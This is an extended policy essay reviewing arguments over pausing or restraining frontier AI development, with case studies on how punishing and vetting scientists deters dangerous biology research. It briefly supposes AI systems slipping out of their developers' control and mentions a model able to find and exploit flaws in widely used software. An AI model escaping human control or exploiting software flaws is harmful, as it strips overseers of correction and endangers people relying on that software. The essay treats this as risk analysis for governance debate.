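In 2024, before the Mechanize essay appeared, Dave Karpf reviewed the technology magazine *WIRED*'s coverage of human cloning. Between 1997 and 2002 the magazine repeatedly presented cloning as inevitable, and a February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. None of its forecasts came true. Karpf thinks its writers imagined a lone genius breaking the rules, but real science needs laboratories, colleagues and a lot of money, most of it public. A university team that cloned a child in secret would have had to lie to its ethics board, and everyone involved would have risked their career on a procedure that took 277 attempts in sheep.

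The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident claims that a technology is inevitable, including those from AI companies. But Karpf's explanation for the failure does not apply well to AI. Private companies spend enormous sums on frontier AI, they don't need an ethics board's permission to train a model, and their researchers get rich from the work instead of losing their jobs over it.

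### The race between states

Politicians and companies most often defend fast AI development by pointing to a rival. They argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead and the world will be no safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri found this argument in statements by American senators and the vice president, and in submissions to the government from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Abiri sees a similar logic in China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

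A simple game with invented numbers illustrates what the argument proves. Suppose two states each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and each ends up with 1. A state does worst by holding back alone, but both would be better off if they held back together.

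An agreement to hold back has to make cheating unattractive. Let q be the chance that the other side detects cheating early enough to start racing again. A state that cheats then gets 4 with probability 1 − q and 1 with probability q, for an average of 4 − 3q. This is less than 3, the reward for keeping the agreement, when q is above one third. Verification has to be better the more valuable AI is. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, for example, q would have to be above 7/9, or about 78%.

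The result also depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. If each feared losing control of its own system, and so valued racing alone at only 2, it would keep the agreement without inspections, as long as it expected the other to do the same.

Ferguson concludes that the race calls for joint restraint and proposes an arms-control agreement between the United States and China. Ferguson argues that China should want one now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American cyberattack, and that the United States should want one because a cornered China might seize control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Together the two countries could try to keep others from getting models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

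Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, also start from China's weakness but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China would sign a treaty in order to catch up while American courts held American companies to it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. Both accounts of China's motives could be right, since a state may sign out of fear and then cheat when it sees a chance. A treaty would therefore depend mainly on verification, and Ferguson does not explain how either side would check on the other.

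Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. Amodei has a milder plan, in which export controls slow authoritarian states by a few years and democracies use some of that time to build AI more carefully. Both plans assume that a state can hold back AI development, at least in another country. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could never verify computing power or model weights, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. But to keep chips from an adversary, officials must be able to trace some of them. A treaty would require that too, and inspectors would also have to know what China does with the chips it already has.

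Abiri doubts that winning the race would bring much security, because leads in AI do not last. By one measure from 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Ferguson reports that Anthropic itself estimated in 2026 that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Short leads weaken the case for sacrificing safety to gain a few months, but they also mean that a country that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

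### Banning development while existing models stay in use

Koonin's distinction between use and development also counts against the third constraint. The benefits Koonin describes as "arriving now" come from models that already exist. A government could forbid companies to train more capable models and still let hospitals, farmers and programmers keep the ones they have. Most of the people Koonin expects to resist would then lose nothing they already enjoy, so a ban might last longer than Koonin thinks.

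Such a ban would be hard to draft. A model that nobody may retrain goes out of date, so doctors would want developers to add information about new drugs and research. But a rule that allows updates could also let developers make the model more capable, and regulators would have to decide when an updated model counts as a more capable one. They could exempt narrow medical and scientific systems, which would preserve some future benefits as well as present ones.

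Investors whose returns depend on the next generation of models would also oppose a halt. Ferguson cites estimates that companies could spend up to $9 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years, much of it in the expectation of better systems. A political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. These investors are fewer than Koonin's oncologists and farmers, but they are better organised and have more to lose.

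A ban on building new models would lose their benefits, even if people could keep using today's models. Koonin expects the economic gains from AI to compound, so the loss would grow with every year of a ban. Barnett and colleagues hope that full automation will produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If they are even partly right, then during a ten-year ban some people would die of diseases that better models would have helped to cure.

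## The case that restraint is possible but does more harm than good

A successful ban would prevent some cures from being developed. Some opponents of restraint worry more about the powers governments would need to enforce a ban, and about what would happen when it ended. They also fear that badly designed rules would leave AI to less careful developers.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

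In an online debate among AI researchers and writers about pausing AI development, Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the world was unlikely to agree on a pause. Belrose thought a successful pause would be worse than none, because a global government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, explained in the same debate why enforcement would have to be so strong. Any country that broke the ban could become very rich, and governments have failed to close tax havens, where the reward for not cooperating is much smaller. Training also gets cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, computation could return to its original price within about a decade. Algorithms improve faster. In image recognition,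 the computing power needed for a given result had been halving roughly every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of training a given model would halve about every seven months, and a run that now costs $100 million would cost less than $1 million in four years. Watching a few large data centres would then no longer be enough. To stop algorithms from improving, inspectors would also have to control what researchers publish and tell one another.

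This argument is about bans that last for decades. Matthew Barnett was undecided about a short pause. He thought a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that.

Heninger replies that past pauses of about fifty years needed only ordinary institutions. Heninger also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a long pause. If algorithmic progress halved the cost every three years instead of every nine months, the same hundredfold fall would take about nine years instead of four. Heninger doubts that force would make a ban last for centuries, since any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it.

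But the technologies in Heninger's main examples did not become a hundred times cheaper while regulators held them back. Nuclear plants stayed expensive and easy to see. The precedents therefore support a ban of ten or twenty years better than a permanent one. An unenforceable ban might also fail without creating a police state, because citizens and governments that disliked the surveillance could let it lapse.

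Barnett and Scher (2025) offer a different reply in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. (Peter Barnett also wrote *The Closing Window*.) They want an international halt, and argue that the way to achieve it with the least risk of authoritarian rule is a treaty that countries agree to early, enforce together and apply equally to themselves. They rate the risk that a halt would lock in a bad regime as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

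AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors full access to the major AI companies. This would be much less intrusive than a police state, but it would work only as long as nobody else could build a frontier model.

### Overhang

A pause might also make progress more sudden. If governments banned the training of more capable models for ten years but let chipmakers carry on, developers could put all the extra computing power into training when the ban ended. People in the debate call this unused potential an overhang. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

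Belrose thinks sudden progress is dangerous because researchers make AI safe by trial and error. They see how a model misbehaves, correct it, and use it to help check the next one. This process works best when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. During a pause, researchers would have no stronger models to study, so they might learn little in the extra years.

Governments could lift the ban in stages. Belrose answers that developers would still gain computing power faster than if nobody had paused, and doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. If governments released the sixteenfold backlog over five years, ordinary progress would bring the total increase to 64-fold, a doubling every ten months instead of every thirty. However, the computing capacity of the largest AI sites has lately been doubling in less than ten months, because companies buy more chips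 as well as better ones. A staged release therefore need not be more abrupt than current growth, provided that spending did not surge at the same time.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes Heninger's search for overhang in several hundred graphs of other technologies. The graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a product's average cost and the quantity made, and from 21 case studies, which mostly track record performance. If the overhang argument is right, a graph should show steady growth, then a flat stretch, then a fast climb back to the old trend. Where Heninger found that shape, Heninger looked for the cause. A case counted as overhang only if something external, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and the catch-up came from an input that had kept improving in the meantime, as chips might for AI.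 Heninger also looked for technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to more urgent work. Apart from a new record in 1947, it did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, although they did not quite reach the pre-war trend. Heninger notes that the record had little economic or military importance. If it had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother.

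Progress in fibre-optic cables fit the pattern, but nobody had held it back. It stalled because the next design needed three changes at once. Prohibition in the United States was an actual ban, in force from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Heninger could not find the cost of producing alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after repeal than they had before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

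Heninger offers three tentative reasons why overhang is rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Second, a ban deters investors and students, who may be slow to return. Third, if the banned industry is a big customer for one of its inputs, that input will improve more slowly during the ban. Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though overhang remains plausible.

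Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it appears. A technology can show an overhang only if an outside constraint stopped its progress and was later lifted, and Heninger does not say how many of the graphs met that condition. If only a few did, finding one partial match would not be strong evidence that overhangs are rare.

The point about customers also depends on the kind of ban. Record-breaking cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a ban that emptied the data centres would slow chip development. A ban that let people go on using existing models would keep the data centres busy. Doctors and farmers would resist this kind of ban least, but it might build up the largest overhang.

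The fear of an overhang is also in some tension with the fear of a permanent ban. If governments rarely lift bans completely, a sudden jump is unlikely, but a pause meant to last a few years may never end. Matthew Barnett gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors.

### Who would go on developing AI

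Belrose expects a pause in some countries to push the least cautious researchers to work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, while illegal laboratories rent computing power abroad. Others would exploit loopholes, for example by building more efficient models that stay under the legal size limit. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, includes the related worry that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, and so would lose ground to the rest if enforcement is poor.

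Even without a pause, careful companies already face this problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. In September OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A common rule would let these companies slow down without falling behind rivals under the same law, but Belrose's objection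 still applies to rivals abroad.

Only a small minority of employees signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) cites an early count of about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google. A leading company may also have commercial reasons to welcome a rule that slows everyone.

Rules can protect large companies from competition even when nobody intends it. A safety report that costs $10 million to prepare is 1% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best models would protect the companies that own those models even more, since no newcomer could legally overtake them.

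Legislators try to spare small companies by setting a threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model, not counting earlier experiments. A high threshold may therefore miss capable models, but lowering it enough to cover them would also catch the start-ups it was meant to protect.

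Governments might also take over the work. If a law banned private training but exempted national security work, development could continue in military projects with less public scrutiny. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the US government will bar private companies from the most advanced work and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028. Barnett and Scher think such a project would reduce misuse by outsiders, but rate its risks of war, loss of control and a lasting authoritarian regime as high. Their objection to a race run by one state counts against a national ban that lets the state carry on, but not against the joint halt they favour.

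### Preparing to regulate instead

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what AI systems that powerful will be able to do. They also assume that the military uses of these systems will make some government oversight unavoidable, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the danger is obvious to start building them.

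Opponents of early rules argue that officials predict technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. SB 1047's cost threshold might have become obsolete even faster. A law has to use something measurable, such as the cost of training, as a proxy for danger, and that measure may stop being a good indicator of danger. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill, though they accept that agencies are less accountable to voters. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified danger appears.

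Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are about information and staff. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock want to revive that kind of reporting. They would add independent audits, tests of new models by government experts, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would also pay enough to hire people who understand the technology, and set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing model weights.

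The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worth the money. But they want to hinder innovation as little as possible, so they reject bans, drug-style licensing and a moratorium on data centres. They say that AI research would continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

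A government with more capacity could also abuse it, so Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appear to have used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish an American company. Yet they admit that a government might need such powers in a real emergency. This is the weakest part of the plan, because officials could have excellent information about a dangerous model and still lack the legal authority to stop it.

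This plan overlaps with Peter Barnett's call for governments to preserve their options, but Barnett is most concerned with the option to halt development. Tracking chips would help preserve that option. Hiring experts and collecting reports would help a government decide whether a halt was necessary, but would not keep one possible.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement about restraint is about values, such as how much freedom or growth to give up for safety. But people who think restraint works, people who think it fails and people who think it backfires also disagree about several matters of fact:

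- **Whether scientists are deterred.** If a few prosecutions frighten a whole field, states can restrain it cheaply. If determined researchers carry on, enforcement has to become more intrusive.
- **Whether regulators slow what they license.** A licensing system might stop only dangerous work, hold back useful work as well, or approve nearly everything and restrain very little.
- **Whether work moves.** Heninger thinks centres of invention rarely re-form abroad, while Koonin and Belrose expect strict rules to drive developers away.
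- **Whether states restrain themselves.** Koonin expects them to break agreements that cost them a real advantage. Maas's abandoned weapons projects suggest that they sometimes hold back, though often for other reasons than danger.
- **Whether governments can find AI training.** As long as frontier models need huge sites, inspectors can leave everyone else alone. If small sites become enough, the police-state argument gets stronger.
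- **Whether governments have the will.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a detailed plan for a halt but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Winter and Bullock see this as a reason to ask for less, while Peter Barnett wants to keep a halt possible in case governments change their minds.

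## Whether punishing and vetting scientists deters dangerous research

When a government punishes a scientist, it usually hopes to deter others. It can also vet scientists before they may handle dangerous materials, which keeps some people away from those materials whether or not they fear the law.

Punishment and vetting can also affect researchers who never meant to break a rule. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful work because they fear breaking a rule by accident or having the authorities mistake their work for a crime. Suppose a virologist thinks a project carries a 1% chance of an accidental violation, which would cost $3 million in legal fees and lost earnings. The expected loss is $30,000, so the virologist will drop the project if it is worth less than that. Harsher penalties raise the expected loss for honest researchers as well as for offenders, while clearer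 rules lower it mainly for honest researchers. A government that wants to slow a whole field might welcome some chilling, but it is a drawback for one that wants to stop only the dangerous part.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. According to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China's 'gene-edited babies' trial*, his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two women gave birth to three children. Other scientists condemned the experiment because the babies had not been at high risk of HIV and the editing might have given them harmful mutations that they could pass on to their own children.

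On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. All three pleaded guilty at a closed trial (Moritsugu 2019, *Chinese scientist linked to gene-edited babies sentenced to prison*, Associated Press). The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who had injected the embryos, got two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist, got a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The health ministry banned the three from reproductive medicine for life, and the science ministry barred them from applying for research funds. A draft paper on the experiment listed ten authors, according to MIT Technology Review, but the court punished only these three.

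Prosecutors used this charge because China had no law against implanting an edited embryo. Biopolitical Times' *Reactions to Jail Sentences for "CRISPR Babies" Scientists, and What Comes Next* quotes two Chinese bioethicists, Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, who called the charge "ridiculous" but said that nothing else the team had done was a crime in China. The charge applied because none of the three had qualified as a doctor, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing would presumably not have faced it.

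China's legislature closed this gap in 2020. The new Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical principles. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. Illegal medical practice could already bring up to ten years in prison, according to legal scholars cited in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. The amendment therefore mattered more for whom prosecutors could charge than for the length of sentences.

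Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, told Scientific American that the verdict was "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". Kehkooi Kee of Tsinghua University thought the sentence should have been harsher, to deter others. But both were speaking within days of the verdict and predicting what other people would do. No other team announced the birth of a gene-edited baby in the first few years afterwards. The verdict may have deterred them, but hardly anyone may have wanted to try anyway, since most of the field already thought the procedure premature.

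Wei also feared that researchers would struggle to get approval for trials that edit adult patients' cells without affecting their descendants, although he had not yet heard of a case. If research did slow, the wider field seems to have recovered. Early-stage trials in China, many of them of cell and gene therapies, have surged in recent years, according to Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death*.

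He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to research. When the *New York Times* interviewed him in January 2026, he was living in an apartment in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing. An unnamed sponsor provided the apartment and a bodyguard. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the interview, reports that the authorities have taken his passport. He Jiankui told the *Times* that he was editing genes again, but only in mice, to find treatments for Alzheimer's disease and an inherited muscle disease. He also said that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had recently offered him a job. In 2020 Wei had thought it unlikely that he would ever work in a Chinese institution again.

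The example that the court set is probably weaker now. In 2020 a young scientist would have seen a ruined career, but the man punished served three years, became famous and still has a laboratory. The punishment is still severe enough that few people would choose it. But companies in other countries are now openly pursuing embryo editing, so a scientist with the same ambition may no longer need to break the law.

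### A death in a Shanghai trial

In a later Chinese case, a Shanghai team led by the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu developed a gene-editing therapy for a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder. She received an injection on 24 March 2025 and died a week later. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reports that a hospital's ethics committee had approved the study without receiving all the safety evidence it had asked for. The consent form did not prominently mention the risk of death. Investigators also found that Qiu's team had not promptly told the hospital's study leader about warning signs in a safety test on primates.

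By 2 April the ethics committee had concluded that the therapy caused the death, and it stopped the study. The hospital later paid a modest fine to a local health authority, but nobody publicly punished Qiu, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). In February 2026 the team published a paper in *Nature* that did not mention the girl. *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks research misconduct, revealed her death in July 2026. In November the Shanghai authorities announced that Qiu and another leading researcher had lost their jobs. Both also lost access to government science projects for five years.

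The hospital and a local health authority already knew that a child had died, so the authorities did not have to discover the offence. It still took more than 19 months and reporting by two news organisations before the researchers faced a serious penalty. A scientist who followed this case might conclude that punishment depends on whether a journalist finds out. New Chinese rules, in force since May 2026, limit such trials to top hospitals and increase the penalties, but higher penalties will not help much if officials keep such cases quiet.

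### Three American cases

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He took out some of their bone marrow, added new genes to the cells and put them back. The university's committee for research on human subjects had not approved the experiment. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported it that October, the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, found that Cline had broken its rules. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his division, but was never prosecuted.

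The institutes could punish Cline for experiments in other countries because their rules were a condition of American funding. The penalty would have meant much less to a scientist with a private backer. In the following years, American officials set up a special review process for gene therapy. Researchers began the first approved gene-transfer study in 1989 and the first approved treatment in 1990. Cline's case had shown them that they could be punished for going ahead without permission, but they also lacked a reliable way to get genes into human cells, so most of the ten-year wait may have had nothing to do with fear of punishment.

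In January 2003 Thomas Butler, an infectious disease specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. A bioterrorism scare followed. Butler then signed a confession that he had destroyed the vials himself, but later said he had signed under duress. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. One of his lawyers said the charges they added after the first indictment were mainly about payments from drug companies for unrelated research, according to The Scientist's *Thomas Butler convicted*.

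On 1 December 2003 a jury convicted Butler on 47 counts, including fraud and improperly shipping plague samples, but acquitted him of smuggling plague into the country and of lying to the FBI. In March 2004 the judge sentenced him to two years in prison, taking seven years off a possible nine (Malakoff 2004, *Butler Gambles on Appeal*). Butler also had to pay a $15,000 fine and repay the university $38,675 (Tanne 2004, *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined*). An appeals court upheld the conviction, and in May 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

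Butler told the judge that he had shipped the bacteria to Tanzania because they belonged to its government, which wanted to continue joint research. The shipment had a lawful purpose and his offence was in how he sent it, so such a prosecution might lead other researchers to give up similar work. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* noted fear among prominent American bioscientists after the first prosecutions under the new bioterrorism laws. Butler's colleagues also supported him. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Support of Thomas C. Butler* lists protests from four Nobel laureates and the presidents of two national academies. Miller's *Thomas Butler loses appeal* reports that a National Academy of Sciences committee met while Butler was still in prison to discuss how to help him find work. AI Impacts argued that laws work best when social norms support them.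 He Jiankui lost the respect of most of his peers, but many of Butler's peers thought the government had behaved worse than Butler had.

J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee plasma physicist, went to prison for sharing military research. He had worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma, and let two research students, one from China and one from Iran, see restricted data. He also disclosed some of the research in lectures in China, according to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009). A jury convicted him in September 2008 on 18 counts of conspiracy, fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act, and a judge sentenced him to four years in July 2009.

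The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's appeal in October 2011. He began his sentence in 2012 and left prison in February 2015. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes the case as the first conviction for a "deemed export", in which someone gives controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States. The Air Force cancelled the project.

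Roth testified that he had not believed he was breaking the law. If that is true, a longer sentence would not have deterred him, because people do not weigh a penalty they think does not apply to them. His conviction could still deter others who learn from it that the rule exists. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news website, called it a forceful reminder of what can happen to researchers who ignore export controls. A university might respond by training its staff better, which would be deterrence, but it might also keep foreign students out of projects the law allows them to join, which would be chilling. The case alone does not show which response was more common.

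### How the United States vets scientists

American controls on dangerous germs began with the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group. In May 1995 he ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. Police found the vials unopened in his car, but no law forbade him to have them. As with He Jiankui, prosecutors had to use a law written for something else, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that planned the first controls, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security*.

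From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received "select agents", a federal list of dangerous germs and toxins that includes anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that only kept agents they already had did not need to register. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, killing five people. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories with anthrax, but the list was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to anyone who possessed a select agent and barred certain people from access to them.

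A laboratory now has to tell the government which agents it wants, who will handle them, where, and for what purpose. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate, and it usually has to renew the certificate every three years. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access and repeats the check every three years. The law excludes these groups:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that can bring more than a year in prison
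- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people who are in the country illegally
- people whom a court has declared mentally incompetent or committed to an institution
- citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Investigators concluded that the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 had probably come from a federal laboratory. A criminal record check might not stop someone who already works there and has a clean record. For the most dangerous agents on the list, employers must therefore also judge whether each person is suitable, keep watching for changes and train staff to report suspicious behaviour.

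The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, the latest year with full figures. It granted 4,210 approvals that year and rejected 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had criminal convictions, three used drugs, one was under indictment and one had been found mentally incompetent. Four appealed and none succeeded. The program carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. In 2025 it made about 169 inspections, judging by the reports issued and still pending. A government shutdown limited its work for six weeks that year.

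The low number of refusals could mean that vetting hardly matters, or that people who expect to fail do not apply. The program sometimes punishes violations. Scientists need separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to drugs. The Federation of American Scientists mentions four reported violations of this rule, two of which led to civil penalties of between $40,000 and $1 million.

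The system has also shrunk. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012, so the number of people fell by about a third in 12 years. Some laboratories may have left to avoid the rules, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Joining can also be slow, and one application that the program approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

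### What the rules did to lawful research

The best evidence on whether security laws discourage research comes from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* compares American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. They counted papers and authors, traced who worked with whom, and left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as reviews. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not restrict, as a comparison. If anthrax and Ebola research changed and *Klebsiella* research did not, the laws would be a likely cause.

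The laws did not shrink the field. The number of papers per year rose markedly after 2002, and new authors kept entering it. There was no mass exodus of American scientists, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors left the field faster than before, while those studying *Klebsiella* did not. Morse suggests that many of those who left the field may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

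Americans wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. The drop in anthrax papers looks like a chilling effect, because the strictest rules were about possessing such bacteria, which this research did not require. But researchers may also have had other reasons to drop foreign partners, such as new grants for work at home.

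The largest change was in cost. The table shows the average number of papers for every million dollars of research funding.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If the number of papers per million dollars had fallen only as fast for anthrax and Ebola as it did for *Klebsiella*, researchers would have published about 11 anthrax papers per million dollars instead of 3, and about 9 Ebola papers instead of 6. By this comparison, something specific to the listed agents made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times as expensive.

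The laws may not explain all of the rise in research costs. Morse points out that the study did not consider the type of research being funded. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories cost far more than work in a test tube, and researchers may have done more of them after 2002. Morse adds that universities increasingly expected scientists to pay their own salaries out of grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too. The government also increased biodefence spending very quickly, and a field with so much new money may spend much of it on buildings and equipment before it publishes anything. The same rules covered anthrax and Ebola, so if they were the main cause, it is odd that the cost of anthrax research rose so much more than the cost of Ebola research.

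Still, researchers described burdens that would raise costs. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, that paperwork doubled the time their work took and that research money went on guards, cameras and walls. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes an Army virologist who got access to a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into even a laboratory one level lower. In an earlier survey, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for the required security upgrades.

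The rules did not deter the researchers, who carried on despite the higher costs. Higher costs can still restrain a field, because a fixed budget then pays for fewer experiments. When the government tightened the rules after 2001, it also raised spending by more than enough to cover the extra cost. Without that money, the same rules might have reduced the number of papers.

Scientists accepted vetting in principle. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Some seem to have acted on similar worries. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent research rather than meet the new requirements, and some curators reportedly destroyed collections of microbes instead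 of registering them. Morse notes that many collections were already short of money, so it is hard to say how many were destroyed because of the rules.

### Why a few famous cases cannot measure deterrence

None of this shows how many dangerous experiments the law prevented. Two countries could each convict five scientists even if the law deterred people in only one of them. Say 500 scientists in the first country wanted to do a forbidden experiment, the law deterred 495 of them (99%), and the police caught the other five. In the second, 100 scientists wanted to do it, the law deterred none of them, and the police caught five. To tell the two countries apart, researchers would have to count both the scientists who were deterred and the offenders who weren't caught.

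The known offenders are also an unusual group. Journalists exposed Cline, He Jiankui and Qiu, and Butler reported his own missing vials. He Jiankui announced his experiment at a conference because he wanted credit for it. Scientists who want fame have to tell people about their work, so their offences are fairly easy to detect. Someone who wants a weapon, or a method that a company can use in private, has no reason to tell anyone and could be far less likely to be caught than these cases suggest.

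Records of theft have a similar weakness. From 2004 to 2010 American laboratories reported 88 losses of select agents and no thefts, and in 2024 they again reported no thefts. But a laboratory might never notice if a thief took a few cells and grew more. Thefts may also have been rare before the rules. Even if one happened every three years on average, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none in seven years. Anyone with some training can also isolate many of the listed germs from soil or animals instead of stealing them. The rules are more useful for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature.

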